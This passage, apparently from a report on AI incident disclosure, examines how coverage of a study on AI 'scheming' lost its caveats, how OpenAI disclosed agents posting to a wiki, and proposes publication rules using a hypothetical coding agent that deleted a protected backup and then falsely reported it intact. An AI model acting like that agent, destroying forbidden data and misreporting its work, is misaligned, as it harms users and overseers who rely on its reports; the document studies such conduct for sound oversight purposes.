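Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported "nearly 700 incidents of scheming" and wrote that chatbots were scheming nearly five times as often as in October. The article dropped the word "related" and presented an increase in reports as an increase in the behavior. It did explain that the cases came from users on X, and it kept the researchers' description of most of the deception as "low-stakes", but it left out the scores and the possibility of forged screenshots.

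Other outlets made different mistakes. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* gave the sample as over 18,000 transcripts, when it was 183,420 posts. That error raises the share of incidents in the sample from 0.4% to about 3.9%. TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026) called the incidents "cases of AI misuse". That phrase normally means misuse by people, which the researchers had told their scoring model to exclude.

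The figure then entered an incident database. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* classifies the study as an "AI incident" on the grounds that the harms are "realized rather than merely potential". An AI system wrote the explanation, which cites risks to critical infrastructure and, in the same sentence, concludes that the criteria for harm to it are met. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had found some real harm, including lost databases and a long outage at Amazon's cloud service, but described most of it as limited or easy to reverse.

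The OECD entry lists 15 web pages but not the paper. All 15 are about the same study, and two pairs have almost the same headline, so the 15 count as one source. The monitor's software classified them inconsistently, labeling one article a hazard because no direct harm had been reported and the others incidents. A notice at the top warns readers not to present the information as the OECD's official view, but nothing in it indicates that the underlying posts are unverified.

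By summer the researchers were running a permanent observatory, and the incidents were being called "loss of control" incidents. In August, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covered the more than 300 cases counted for July and listed "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms. Eastern Eye reported over 1,600 incidents for 2026, which the observatory considered probably an underestimate because an incident is counted only if someone notices it and posts about it on X. The observatory may well be right, but a count can miss most of the real incidents and still include many false ones.

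The doubts could disappear without anyone in this chain being dishonest, because each writer shortened the previous version and the qualifications were the easiest part to cut. The researchers could have made the doubt harder to cut by putting it in the phrase that everyone would copy, for example "698 unverified reports of AI scheming or related behavior".

### When to publish

Publishing early lets people protect themselves and lets outsiders add evidence. On September 4, 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on the old German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

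Within hours of the report's release, an independent researcher was finding other sites where agents had posted. Volunteers soon traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Axios reported in the same article that much of this "isn't independently confirmed" and that nobody had linked most of the new sites to a company.

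OpenAI had not hurried before then. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks. It also notes that the EU code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the incident did not clearly fit either category.

On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and reports on six other cases from the previous six months, which Fried and Sabin (2026) also covered in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. The outsiders' publication seems to have led OpenAI to publish these sooner, though it may already have been planning some of this.

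There are also good reasons to wait. A correction won't reach everyone who saw the accusation, and the delivery-app hoax would have hurt a real company if Newton had printed it as fact. Publicity can spoil later evidence, since new witnesses may repeat what they have read. It can also help the developer identify the person who made the report. If the report contains a prompt that makes a model do something dangerous, publishing the prompt can help attackers.

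The choice depends on what the channel would publish. Let H be the harm that publication would prevent if the report is true, and D the damage it would do if the report is false. Publication does more good than harm, on average, when the probability that the report is true exceeds

D / (D + H)

A notice advising users of coding agents to keep a backup out of the agent's reach would do almost no damage if the report were false. With D = 1 and H = 20, the threshold is about 5%, so the staff could publish that advice at their starting estimate of 10%. Naming the product might do damage of 30 if the report were false, for the same benefit. That would raise the threshold to 60%, so they should wait for the reruns before naming it. The numbers are guesses, but writing them down makes it easier for colleagues to challenge them.

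Waiting can also cause harm. At the earlier example's rate of 600 deletions a day, about 27,000 more backups would be deleted during a 45-day delay. Even if the report has only a 10% chance of being true, the expected loss is 2,700 backups.

The channel should give a developer a chance to respond before naming its product, because the developer may have a simple explanation or spot an error. To protect the reporter, the staff should describe the claim to the developer in their own words. They should publish the developer's reply, but the developer should not be able to veto publication of the verdict.

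Without a deadline, a developer can delay publication indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more time. Software security researchers address this problem by setting deadlines. CERT/CC has traditionally published vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has fixed them, and Google's Project Zero made 90 days its standard. A channel for AI reports could use 45 days, with one extension if the developer gives a date for a fix. On the first day, the channel should ask the developer to preserve its logs, because some may be gone after 30 days.

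A developer can refuse to search its logs and then dismiss the report as unverified. An overworked channel can leave a report at "received" until everyone forgets it. To prevent this, the channel's staff should state why a report remains unverified, as in "The developer declined to search its logs", and give the date of the next review. They can also publish how many reports have each label and how long they have had it. If 80 reports have been waiting for more than six months, outsiders can then tell that the channel has a problem, even though they can't see the reports.

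A channel could combine all this into one rule:

1. If the report describes a serious danger that readers can avoid now, publish the precaution at once, label the report "received" and tell the developer at the same time.
2. If the claim is already spreading widely, publish its current labels and what the staff are checking. If hardly anyone has seen it, stay silent, because a denial would spread it further.
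3. Otherwise, give the developer seven days to comment on the facts, and decide within 45 days of the report's arrival.
4. Name the product only if the estimate exceeds D / (D + H). If it doesn't, tell the reporter why and include the report in the public totals.
5. Before publishing anything, remove details that could identify the reporter, even if this makes the notice less convincing.

In the backup case, a deletion within 59 reruns would raise the estimate to 84%, above the 60% needed to name the product. If none of the 59 reruns produced a deletion, the estimate would fall to 0.5%, too low even for the general advice. But if the staff thought the deletion might happen in only 0.6% of runs, the estimate after 59 reruns without one would still be about 7%, and they should leave the advice up.

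### A notice for the missing backup

Suppose the reruns went as in the earlier example, with 6 deletions in 100 runs and a false assurance in 4 of them. The user has refused to let the developer search for the session. The channel could publish this:

> **A coding agent deleted a protected backup in 6 of 100 tests, but we have not authenticated the original report, and the reason for the behavior is disputed.** An anonymous user sent us a transcript and said that the agent had deleted a backup after being told to leave it alone, then said the backup was intact. We gave version 3.1 of the agent a similar task 100 times on a nearly full disk. The 6 deletions are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13% under these conditions, and in 4 of them the agent then told us the backup was intact. We don't know how often this happens in ordinary use. The user believes the agent was being deceptive,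 while the developer says the agent checked the wrong folder. Our tests so far do not settle this. We recommend keeping at least one backup where the agent cannot reach it, and we ask anyone who has seen something similar to save the complete log before contacting us. We will review this notice in 30 days.

The heading includes both the result and the doubts because many people will copy only the heading. The notice omits the dates of the user's sessions, the count of 2 in about 40, and any wording from the log, because these could help the developer find the user's account.

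If none of the 100 runs had produced a deletion, the staff could publish a different heading, "Reported backup deletion not reproduced in 100 tests of version 3.1." They would add that the result makes a deletion rate above about 3% unlikely under those conditions, and that the user may still have described a real event.
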